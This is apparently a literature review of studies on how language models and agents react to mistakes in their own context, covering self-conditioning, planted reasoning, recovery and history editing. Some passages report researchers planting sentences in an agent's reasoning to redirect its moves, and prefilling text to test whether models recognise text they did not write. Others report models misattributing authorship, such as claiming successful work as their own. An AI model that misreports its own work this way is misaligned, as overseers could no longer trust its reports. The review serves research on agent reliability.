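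A preference for the user's value is weak evidence that a model treats its own words as interventions, because whoever says that a letter stands for 47 is setting its value rather than reporting a hidden fact. A more direct test would use a fact that the model can't work out or remember, such as the time of a particular meeting. Researchers could state the time once, as either the user's words or the model's, and measure how much each version raised the probability the model gives that time. If the model treated its own words as interventions, the probability would rise when the user stated the time but not when the model did.

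The base models have only learned to predict web text, so they have had little reason to treat the user and assistant labels differently. Their neutrality is roughly how the imitator in the original argument behaves. The preference for the user's value appears to come from later training. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on human preference data, this preference grew, and fine-tuning on reasoning datasets reduced it. The weight a model gives its own turn is also fairly easy to change. A few hundred steps of targeted training could move the preference in either direction, and training on letters and numbers carried over to objects and colours.

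Pan and colleagues suggest that reasoning data may teach a model to use its own reasoning as a source of information. In Tsui's experiments, similar data taught models to correct themselves. The two effects are compatible, because reasoning traces contain both results that later steps depend on and passages that withdraw earlier results. A model trained on such traces could learn to rely heavily on its latest statement, especially if it looks like a correction.

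### One sentence in the reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how much weight a reasoning model gives to a single sentence. Their agent, built on gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. At every step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. The researchers cut off its reasoning partway and made it choose immediately, which gave a probability for each move at that point.

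They then added a sentence before the forced choice. Written as if the agent had paused to look at the grid a second time, it gave the move that was currently second in the agent's ranking as the correct one. Their main analysis covers the 201 cases where the named move differed from the one the agent had eventually made in the original run:

| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the sentence | Agent switched to the named move |
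|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70–85% | 92.5% |
| 85–95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the agent's choice in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the claim rather than the interruption.

Replacing the reasoning altogether also shifted the agent's choice. Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with reasoning from another in which the agent had moved differently. The agent gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made on that grid. The first tenth of the borrowed reasoning alone had a similar effect. Telling the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

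This looks very much like a model treating the text in its turn as evidence from someone who had checked. Self-delusion should be weak when the observations reveal the hidden facts, and here the whole grid was visible. But finding the best move takes work, and the sentence implies that the writer has just done it. The hidden variable would then be the computation the model hadn't done, as in the questions about prime numbers.

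The test also made the agent choose immediately after the sentence. If it had had more time to reason, it might have reversed some of the switches. The sentence always went into the agent's own reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would have followed a user's suggestion just as often.

### Can a model recognise text it didn't write?

In all these experiments, someone else wrote the error that appeared under the model's label. If the model can detect this, its response may not show how it treats its own mistakes.

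Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026; experiments first published by Anthropic in 2025) by putting an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply. In its next turn, the model said the word was an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation, adding a pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as intentional, although the text was unchanged.

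The model therefore seems to check whether its earlier internal state fits the word in its reply, which is a closer parallel to the brain's copy of a motor command than the role label is. This check also explains how a model can detect planted text when its input is only a sequence of tokens. The tokens before a word produce the same internal state whether the model or an experimenter chose the word, and that state reflects how likely the word was. The model can't detect planted text that is exactly what it would have written anyway.

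A model could in principle use the same signal to notice its own guesses. If the internal state before "Maxwell" was spread over ten names, later computation could use that uncertainty to give the name little weight. However, an unlikely word that the software picked by chance would look much like a planted one, so the model might treat its own guess as planted. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and still usually fail.

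Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested on a larger scale whether models recognize their own text. They used questions about everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then planted text arguing for the opposite choice in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in an earlier turn. Later they asked the model whether all the text in its turns was its own.

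Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of the planted texts as not its own, depending on where they were placed, and never denied writing text it had written. A more helpful prompt raised the recognition rate to as much as 95% for planted reasoning. But when researchers only asked models to continue a conversation in which a turn had been replaced, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

Models also often resisted planted text, returning to their usual choice, without recognising that the text wasn't theirs. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials when the text was planted in an earlier turn. When the text was planted at the start of its answer, it more often followed the text but said afterwards that it hadn't written it, which also happened in 28% of trials. Across all the models, recognition and resistance were almost unrelated. Unfamiliar style mainly affected recognition, while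 disagreement with the model's usual preference mainly affected resistance.

Models sometimes appeared to recognise their own work for reasons that had little to do with authorship. In longer coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it was successful, and Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of even its successful work. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the transcript. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that models judge an action more favourably when it appears to be their own.

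### What planted errors can measure

Tsui makes a good case for planting errors. When a model fails to correct its own natural mistake, it may not know the right answer. Planting the same mistake under two labels, once as the model's own and once as the user's, rules this out, because a model that corrects the user's version knows the right answer. This makes the method well suited to showing that a label changes what a model does.

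Planting errors is less suited to estimating how often agents get stuck on their own errors. A model would almost never write "1 + 1 = 3" itself, and it can easily fix the error when someone plants it. Its natural mistakes tend to come from the limits of its knowledge or ability, and those same limits make the mistakes look plausible to it.

Recognition probably leads the experiment to understate how much a model relies on its own errors, because a model that detects that planted text is foreign, or merely out of character, may return to its usual behaviour. However, planted text in an odd style could also make the model perform worse through distribution shift, which would inflate the apparent harm. Which effect is larger will depend on the model and the text.

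Researchers can reduce both problems by planting mistakes that the same model made earlier on the same task, after the same history. The model then reads exactly the tokens it would have read if it had just made the mistake. However, Tsui's problem returns, because the model may be unable to correct such a mistake under any label. By planting a correct step at the same point for comparison, researchers can measure how much the mistake damages later steps, whether or not the model could have noticed it.

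## Does one mistake make the next more likely in a long task?

Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total, a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total and writes only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs and the user's words provide the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

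The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of the runs would still have had no mistakes by then. The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly over many turns when they did only one of these tasks. Much of the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the total.

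Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even when each mistake was counted only once. Under this scoring, if a model wrongly writes 47 after "coach", the correct answer to "doubt" becomes −17, and writing −17 gets full marks for that turn.

To separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers would be wrong and then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a long history lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length can't account for this effect, because the histories covered the same number of turns.

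Larger models handled long tasks much better, but not errors in their history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it.

A model that noticed a wrong total and corrected it would be marked wrong for that turn, but this is unlikely to explain much of the fall in accuracy. When every earlier total is wrong, correcting the total means adding about a hundred numbers, and even the frontier models in the study couldn't reliably add more than about six in one turn without written working.

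### A task with no hidden facts

Self-delusion about facts can't explain this result, because the task hides no facts from the model. The dictionary and every word the user has given are in the history. Counting an author's unseen calculations as hidden, as with the questions about prime numbers, doesn't help either. A model that mistook 47 for a carefully calculated total would add −64 to it and write −17, which counts as correct. Self-delusion would explain why a model carries a wrong total forward, but not why its next addition goes wrong.

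This leaves two main explanations that depend on what the history contains: the model infers how competent the history's author is, or it copies what it sees there. Sinha and colleagues mention both. The models certainly copied some features of their history. When their earlier turns contained no written working, the Gemma 3 models stopped writing any, although the prompt told them to think step by step. But copying a format doesn't show that the models copied errors in the same way.

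Inference about competence doesn't easily explain some of the details. If an imitator infers that the author gets a quarter of the totals wrong, it should still give the correct total a probability of 75% and spread the other 25% over many wrong ones. If the software always picks the most likely token, this imitator should almost never make a mistake. Sinha and colleagues repeated the unedited runs with that setting and found the same trends. They also had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and took the most common answer. This should remove errors that are scattered at random, but it helped only a little. The calculation itself therefore seems to get worse, although length may be part of the cause, since the researchers didn't control the histories in these two checks.

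A perfect imitator that inferred its author's competence also wouldn't become less accurate on average as a task went on. In the earlier example, half the authors get 1% of their steps wrong and half get 20% wrong. An imitator would err on 10.5% of first steps and 10.5% of hundredth steps, because about half of its runs end up careful and half careless. For average accuracy to fall, something else, such as the loss of accuracy with length, has to add mistakes that the authors would not have made. The imitator then treats those mistakes as evidence of a careless author and makes more.

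Distribution shift is harder to rule out, since few documents contain a long column of wrong sums. But its effect should shrink as models get better at imitating the text they are given, and Sinha and colleagues found no such improvement in larger models.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how much of the history was wrong, even when all of it was.

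Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at the task rather than produce the most likely continuation of the text. The other is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each new turn more independently. They read the reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. This is a little puzzling, because a model keeping a running total must either start from an earlier answer or add up every number since the first turn. If the previous total was wrong, a score based on the change from that total would normally count the result of the second method as a mistake.

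The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the reasoning models differ from the others in both respects. Ordinary Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when asked to write out their working, though for this test the researchers had to keep the earlier working in the history and generate flawed working with a program. Telling Gemma 3 to check the previous total before each addition helped at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The same instruction barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

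A reasoning model does read its own words while it works on a single turn. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 432. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words. If GPT-5's steps were independent and it never corrected itself, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. A run with so few mistakes gives little evidence about how the model would respond to one.

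Reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of error in the history. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect draft solutions to the problem they were about to solve, and told them to check each draft first. Most of the drafts came from other models. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of these puzzles without a draft, 43% with one incorrect draft and 25% with two. The strongest commercial models lost much less accuracy on competition mathematics. For example, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set of problems, and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed on another.

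Much of this looks like copying. A solution to the Game of 24 can be drawn as a tree that shows which numbers are combined and in what order. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another, and found that the models' new solutions were closer to the incorrect draft than solutions they had written from scratch were. This remained true when the prompt stated plainly that the draft was wrong. If the models had merely been treating the draft as correct, they should have dropped it after this warning, but accuracy still fell on most of the benchmarks.

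The two studies are compatible if the form of the error matters. In the running-sum task, the Qwen3 models were shown only the totals from earlier turns, and a wrong total contains no method to imitate. Cheng and colleagues' drafts contained a whole approach to the problem the model was solving, so the model may start the same way as a failed draft even after rejecting its answer.

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers over several rounds. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while majority voting over separate attempts steadily raised it. So rereading its own work can make a reasoning model less accurate, at least among the models most sensitive to bad drafts.

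*Pigeonholing* (2026) tests whether a bad history matters on problems that are normally easy for a model. It compares accuracy on each problem with and without the model's own wrong answers in earlier turns, using 50 attempts per problem. If difficulty alone caused runs of errors, the same problems should stay easy. After two wrong turns, they did to a fair degree for Gemini 2.5 Pro (rank correlation 0.73) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52), but much less for the small model Gemma 2 9B (0.30) and GPT-4.1 (0.13). Gemma's correlation fell to about zero after ten wrong turns. These correlations show that a bad history can change which problems a model gets right, but they don't measure how much accuracy it loses overall.

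### From running totals to agents

Sinha and colleagues looked for similar failures in three established agent benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant with tools, ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, and WebShop simulates an online shop. From failed trajectories that another team had annotated, they picked out those where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimate that roughly 20% of the GAIA failures, 48% of the ALFWorld failures and 33% of the WebShop failures resemble self-conditioning.

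This is weak evidence that earlier errors caused the failures. Sinha and colleagues caution that whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents repeat a mistake and then succeed. An agent that keeps searching the wrong cupboards may be copying its own actions, but it may also have a bad plan or not know where else to look. The annotations can't distinguish these cases, because nobody reran the tasks with the earlier mistakes removed.

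Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a controlled experiment on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B. They first measured what share of each trajectory's text consisted of failed actions and the resulting error messages. The agent completed 40.1% of tasks when there was no such text, between 11.7% and 16.7% when there was some but less than 40%, and 6.7% when there was 40% or more. GPT-5.1, a larger model, showed the same pattern, completing 80.5% of the household tasks in which it made no such error and 33.3% of those in which it made at least one.

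These figures don't show what effect the errors had, because hard tasks cause both errors and failure. An agent that can't finish also has more time to accumulate error messages. So Wang and colleagues stopped the agent a quarter or half of the way through and continued from the same point with different histories. In some continuations, they inserted one to three failed turns. Each contained an invalid action and an error message, and left the simulated house unchanged. In others, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same amount of text. The agent had the same number of actions left in each continuation.

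| Inserted turns | Where inserted | Success lost with failed turns (points) | Success lost with neutral turns (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A quarter of the way | 4.7 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Halfway | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | A quarter of the way | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Halfway | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | A quarter of the way | 8.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Halfway | 8.8 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

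One failed turn lowered success by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and failed turns lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral ones did. This is good evidence that failures in the history themselves reduce success. But the effect is small compared with the raw gap of 33.4 points between 40.1% and 6.7%. The two effects aren't fully comparable, because a trajectory that is 40% failures usually contains more than three of them. Even so, most of the raw gap probably reflects hard tasks and confused agents rather than the effect of rereading old errors.

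The extra drop in performance from failed turns, compared with neutral text of the same length, also doesn't grow with the number of failures. It averages 2.9 points for one failed turn, about 2.5 for two and about 2.8 for three. The total drop grows mainly because longer neutral text lowers performance more too. If each additional failure made the agent markedly more careless, the extra drop should have been larger after three failures than after one. Differences this small are uncertain, but they look more like a modest fixed penalty than one that grows with each failure.

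Naturally occurring failures may do more harm than inserted ones. An agent may choose an invalid action because of a misunderstanding that lasts for many steps. An inserted action needn't fit the agent's plan, and a model may partly recognise it as foreign, as in the tests of planted text. The experiment also adds the action and the error message together, so it can't show whether the agent was responding to its own mistake or to the error message. A plain message that an action is impossible should make self-delusion unlikely.

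### Errors that agents recover from

An agent can also benefit from a mistake if it learns from fixing it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded attempts at computer and web tasks and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed labels and three researchers checked them. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks without outside help. Recovery took a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though one recovery took 78.

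Duan and colleagues then looked at errors that came after the agent had recovered from an earlier one. The agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, such as typing into the wrong box twice, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Overall, they recovered from 56.8% of later errors, slightly more than the 51.7% for all errors in the dataset. Duan and colleagues conclude that agents may reuse what worked the first time.

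That is plausible, and in-context learning gives a reason to expect it. A history in which a mistake is successfully corrected gives the model an example of correcting mistakes, whereas the edited histories in the running-sum task contained wrong totals that nobody corrected. The model's tendency to continue patterns could therefore help in the first case and hurt in the second.

The 76.0% recovery rate has no proper comparison group, however. To show that the earlier recovery helped, we would need to know how often agents recover from the same types of error when they haven't recovered from one before. Some types are probably easier to fix, so an agent that fixed one such error would be likely to fix the next even if it had learned nothing from the first. The study also pairs each recovered error with every later error in the same attempt, so attempts with many errors count more heavily.

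Recovering from an error is also different from avoiding the next one. If an agent fixes a mistake and then makes it again, Duan and colleagues count the second occurrence as a new error, so an agent that kept typing into the wrong box and kept noticing would score very well on this measure. About a third of the pairs (200 of 613) involved errors of the same type. The study therefore doesn't contradict self-conditioning, since one error could make another both more likely and easier to fix.

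The figure for recovery speed is also slightly misleading. For same-type errors, 79.4% of later recoveries took no more steps than the earlier one. But this includes ties, which should be common when a typical recovery takes two steps, so even an agent that learned nothing would score above 50%.

Partial recovery seems to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some. The last group includes only attempts with at least two errors, so its tasks were probably harder on average. Still, the figures suggest that one unresolved error is often enough to make an attempt fail, whether or not it causes more errors.

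### Do failure rates rise as real tasks go on?

If earlier mistakes were the main cause of later ones, we might expect an agent's risk of failure to rise as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord read the roughly constant failure rate in METR's data on software tasks as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks, in which failing any one fails the whole task. On that reading, agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, but those mistakes don't make the remaining subtasks harder.

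If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, three stretches of work that each have an 80% chance of success have a combined chance of 0.8³, or about 51%. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons across models. Agents therefore fail on short tasks somewhat more often than they would at a constant rate.

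A quarter is what one would expect from a different kind of model, which needs no account of what happens during a task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, in the way that a chess rating measures a player's strength. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h minutes completes a task of t minutes with probability

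h / (h + t)

which is 80% when t is a quarter of h. According to the reply, this approach explains the data about as well as a constant failure rate does. In this model, an agent fails long tasks because they are hard, and nothing has to go wrong at any particular step.

The estimates that led Ord to give up the constant rate also suggested that the risk falls faster for people than for agents. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for modelling failures over time, has a shape parameter k that is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if it falls. Ord's estimate of k was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. METR's human participants completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk had been constant, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord had earlier suggested that people may be better at correcting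 failed subtasks. He also pointed out that the human figures combine people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected anything.

As Zhao showed, differences between tasks can likewise hide a rising risk within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task partly address this problem. If the risk is constant, completing a one-hour task twice should be as likely as completing a comparable two-hour task once, because both require working for two hours at the same risk of failure. If completing the one-hour task twice is more likely, the second hour of the longer task must be riskier than the first.

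Zhao applied this idea to two releases of METR's data. The estimates suggested a rising risk for the five most capable models in the older release, and for three of the five models in the newer release that had enough attempts made at separate times. But when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times METR had actually measured, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models in the newer release.

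The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao's two-length experiments showed that this can be false. Qwen3-8B failed on steps 19 to 24 1.8% of the time when the calculation ended at step 24, but 13.4% of the time when it continued to step 48. If long software tasks are harder from the start, perhaps because they come with longer instructions or more files, the risk would appear to rise in METR's data even if it were constant within each task.

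The same experiments show that risk can rise during a run. If the risk per step were constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Zhao's pilot, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that. Errors in earlier answers can't explain the rise, because Zhao counted only the first wrong step in each run, and every answer before it was correct. A rising failure rate is therefore not enough to show that errors cause further errors, although the reasoning could still have contained slips that the model fixed before answering.

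METR's success rates can't settle this question either, because they measure only whether an agent completed the task, not what it did after its first mistake. METR's researchers also read transcripts of 31 failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 and 32 failed runs by a later model, and found the later model markedly better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information themselves.

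## Does removing mistakes from the history help?

Whether deleting mistakes from the history helps depends on what effects they had outside the text. If written mistakes cause more mistakes, deleting them should help, but a mistake in the history is often also a record of something the agent did. If an agent emails the wrong person, deleting the record doesn't unsend the email, and the agent loses the information it would need to apologise.

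### Deleting failed steps

Sinha and colleagues tried a simple form of deletion on their running-sum task by letting Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it could see, the longer it stayed accurate. Dropping older turns works here because each new total depends only on the previous total and the next word. An agent that needed an instruction from forty turns earlier would lose it. A smaller window also shortens the text, which helps in itself, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gain came from hiding the errors.

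In their household experiment, Wang and colleagues deleted only failed turns, removing the most recent one or two before letting the agent continue. Deleting one failed turn raised success by 2.5 percentage points a quarter of the way through and by 2.0 points halfway. Deleting two raised it by 20.0 and 13.6 points.

The gain from deleting one turn may come mostly from shortening the text. In the same study, adding one neutral turn halfway through lowered performance by 2.3 points, slightly more than deleting a failed turn raised it. Length can't explain the gains from deleting two turns, because adding two neutral turns lowered performance by at most 3.8 points. But these gains don't show that a second failure does far more harm than the first, because the researchers could delete two failures only from histories that contained at least two. Agents with such histories are more likely to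 be stuck in a loop. In one of the study's examples, the agent picks up a bowl, tries an action that isn't available, and then keeps making invalid moves. Deleting the last two attempts might be enough to break a loop like that.

These were favourable conditions for deletion. The failed actions had not changed the simulated house, so the shortened history still described it correctly. The agent lost only the information that those actions didn't work.

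Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied failed tool calls in small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The probability of repeating a failed call, measured over a fixed set of possible calls, rose from 6% to 54% when the call and its error message were in the history. Gumaan also tried replacing the error message with a success message or a neutral acknowledgement. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the increase, so the models were mostly copying the call, whatever message followed it.

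This suggests deleting the call, but that returns the model to the text that led it to make the call. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that in Gumaan's full runs, agents that retried from a clean history repeated the failed call most often and did not complete more tasks. The two results are compatible if the models wouldn't have chosen the calls in the first test themselves. That seems likely, because when the software always picked the most likely token, the models never produced those calls before seeing them fail.

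### Conversations without the model's replies

A more drastic approach is to delete everything the model has said. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models write the next reply in real conversations between people and chatbots, using a reduced history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one written from the full history. Deleting all the model's replies lowered quality modestly, and deleting the user's earlier messages as well lowered it much more. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked about as well as keeping everything, and replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked better than keeping them in full. The model's replies mattered so little partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

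The researchers also looked for replies that repeated something wrong or irrelevant from an earlier reply, which they call context pollution. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it flagged 104 of them (14.3%). In one example, a user gets code for one method of plotting data and then asks for a different method, but the model keeps a setting that applies only to the first. Of the flagged replies, 27 (about 4% of all the replies) repeated a factual error, the type of context pollution closest to self-delusion.

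To check whether length was to blame, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 of the flagged replies. None showed the same problem. This rules out length alone, but the result is weaker than it seems because a model can't carry over code that is no longer there. Some of the problems might also have disappeared by chance if the researchers had regenerated the replies from the original history. In one case, GPT-5.2 mistook the unrelated text for its own and apologised for it, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

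In the main comparison, the earlier replies came from the recorded conversations, so most were written by a different model from the one being tested. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, removing them often made little difference.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) shows more clearly when dropping the model's replies works. In one of its tests, a simulated user reveals a question piece by piece, and the model tends to guess before it has all the pieces. The user's messages together contain everything the model needs. GPT-5-mini solved 15.8% of the coding problems with the full history and 73.7% without its own replies. The researchers had picked problems that the model usually failed with the full history, which exaggerates the gain. A different model's accuracy on a complete set of database questions rose from 56.1% to 69.2%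 without its own replies.

In another test, agents had to solve customers' phone problems by running diagnostic checks. With the full history, three models succeeded 68–79% of the time. Without the assistant's messages, none ever succeeded. Deleting those messages also removed the results of the checks, so the agents repeated the checks until they ran out of steps. The test therefore doesn't show that the agents needed their own words.

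Deleting only the harmful passages would be better, but someone has to find them first. The same study took 111 passages from the assistant's replies in 30 conversations and reran the final turn with and without each one. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average. For 16 passages, removal changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, compared with about nine expected by chance. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from a few passages.

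A second model that reads the whole conversation won't necessarily find those passages. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a reviewing model that writes out what the user wants and then checks the assistant's work against it. Accuracy on the selected coding problems was 16% without review, 53% when the reviewer wrote the requirements from the user's messages alone, and 11% when it could also see the assistant's replies while writing them. Telling the reviewer to rely only on what the user had asked for did not close the gap. These figures come from single runs on a small set of problems. A model that had to preserve the conversation's content when summarizing it flagged no errors in 340 summaries, and accuracy didn't improve.

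The reviewer was not reading text in its own turn, so models' trust in text under their own role label can't explain why the replies misled it. It may have treated the assistant's early guesses as informed interpretations of what the user wanted. In that case, it would have been misled because it overestimated how much the writer knew, regardless of who the writer was.

### When the world still contains the mistake

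Pakhomov and colleagues studied mistakes that had changed something outside the text. They distinguish an agent's record from the world. The record is their term for the history: the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the receipts that tools returned. The world is what the actions changed, such as files and database entries. The record may not match the world, for example when it contains a receipt for a saved draft that no longer exists.

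The researchers froze agents partway through a task and saved both the record and the exact state of the world, so that they could restart from the same point many times. To vary the two separately, they edited one or the other and let a model continue.

The first set of tests used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, using tools to work out what belongs in each slot. The researchers froze 319 runs in which the agent had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued every run with each of four versions of the record, and the wrong value stayed in the grid in all of them. Recovery is the share of up to three unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, that held the right value at the end.

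| Version of the record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points over the empty note. The rewritten record lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with the original, even though only the rewritten record contained the correct value. If the models had just been copying values they could see, the rewritten record should have helped.

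Agents may use the record to decide what work remains, and so not return to a slot that appears finished. This could explain the loss on the rewritten slot, which was 2.3 of the 6.4 points. But the other 4.1 points came from slots that the edit didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that loss. The benefit of the truthful note was more concentrated, with 11.6 of its 15.2 points coming from the slot it named.

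In a separate experiment on the same runs, the researchers also corrected the wrong value in the grid. Rewriting the record lowered performance by 5.5 points when the grid was still wrong, but by only 1.6 points when the grid was right, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between these drops was clear for Claude Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.5.

### A receipt for something that didn't happen

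The second set of tests used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which agents write code to carry out requests. The researchers froze each run just after the agent had successfully changed some data, for example by creating a draft email. They either kept the original success receipt or replaced it with an error message stating that no data had changed. Separately, they restored the database to its state before or after the change. Each cell below gives the share of whole tasks that the two models completed:

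| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success receipt lowered scores by 17 points when the change was missing from the database and raised them by 10 points when the change was present. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models. The receipt's effect depended on the database in the same direction for seven of the eight models, though the evidence was weaker for GPT-5. GPT-4o mini showed no clear pattern.

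The agents didn't rely only on the success receipts. When the change was missing despite a receipt, they sent the same request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change was there. They must often have noticed that it was missing, or repeated the request for some other reason connected with the missing data.

Both experiments have important limits:

- Most continuations inherited another model's history. The AgentCE-Bench runs came from Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the AppWorld runs came from GPT-5.5, so only GPT-5.5 on AppWorld continued its own work. The results show how models take over a task better than they show how models respond to their own mistakes.
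- The truthful note and the rewritten action differed in more than truth. The note came in a user's message, which can make models more willing to correct an error, and carried the label "oracle-verified". It also made clear that work remained. A false note and a truthful edit to the agent's own action would help separate these effects, but the researchers tested neither.
- The two AppWorld receipts differed in content. Only the failure receipt included an explicit statement about the data, and this may have made the agents more likely to repeat the request.
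- On AgentCE-Bench, 71% of continuations used all 24 of their allowed steps, so some agents might have recovered with more time.

The researchers also didn't test deleting the failed turn altogether. Their result counts against rewriting a mistake as a success, which an automatic summary might do by accident, but deletion could have a different effect.

The experiments can't show how often records and worlds disagree in practice, because the researchers created or selected the disagreements. Unnoticed mistakes do seem common in the original AgentCE-Bench runs, though. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent had entered and a receipt had confirmed. In the original AppWorld runs, by contrast, all 72 successful changes were in the database.

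### Mistakes that return from memory

Deleting a mistake may also fail because the agent writes it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that save lessons from one task for use in later ones. Suppose an agent happens to find a mug in the fridge and writes a rule that mugs are kept in fridges. In later tasks it opens the fridge first and saves those trajectories to its memory. If someone deletes the rule, the agent may read the trajectories and write the same rule again. The researchers call this error reproduction.

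Their evidence for reproduction is indirect. They found associations between older rules and newly written ones, but these could also arise if the model tends to draw the same wrong lesson from any similar experience.

The results show that saving more can make an agent worse. Agents using Llama 4 Scout completed 41.6% of household tasks when they stored only trajectories, 42.7% when they stored only rules and summaries, and 33.3% when they stored both. On simulated science tasks, they scored 7.2% when they stored both, below the 9.4% of a standard agent without this kind of memory. But Gemma 4 31B did best on the science tasks when it stored both.

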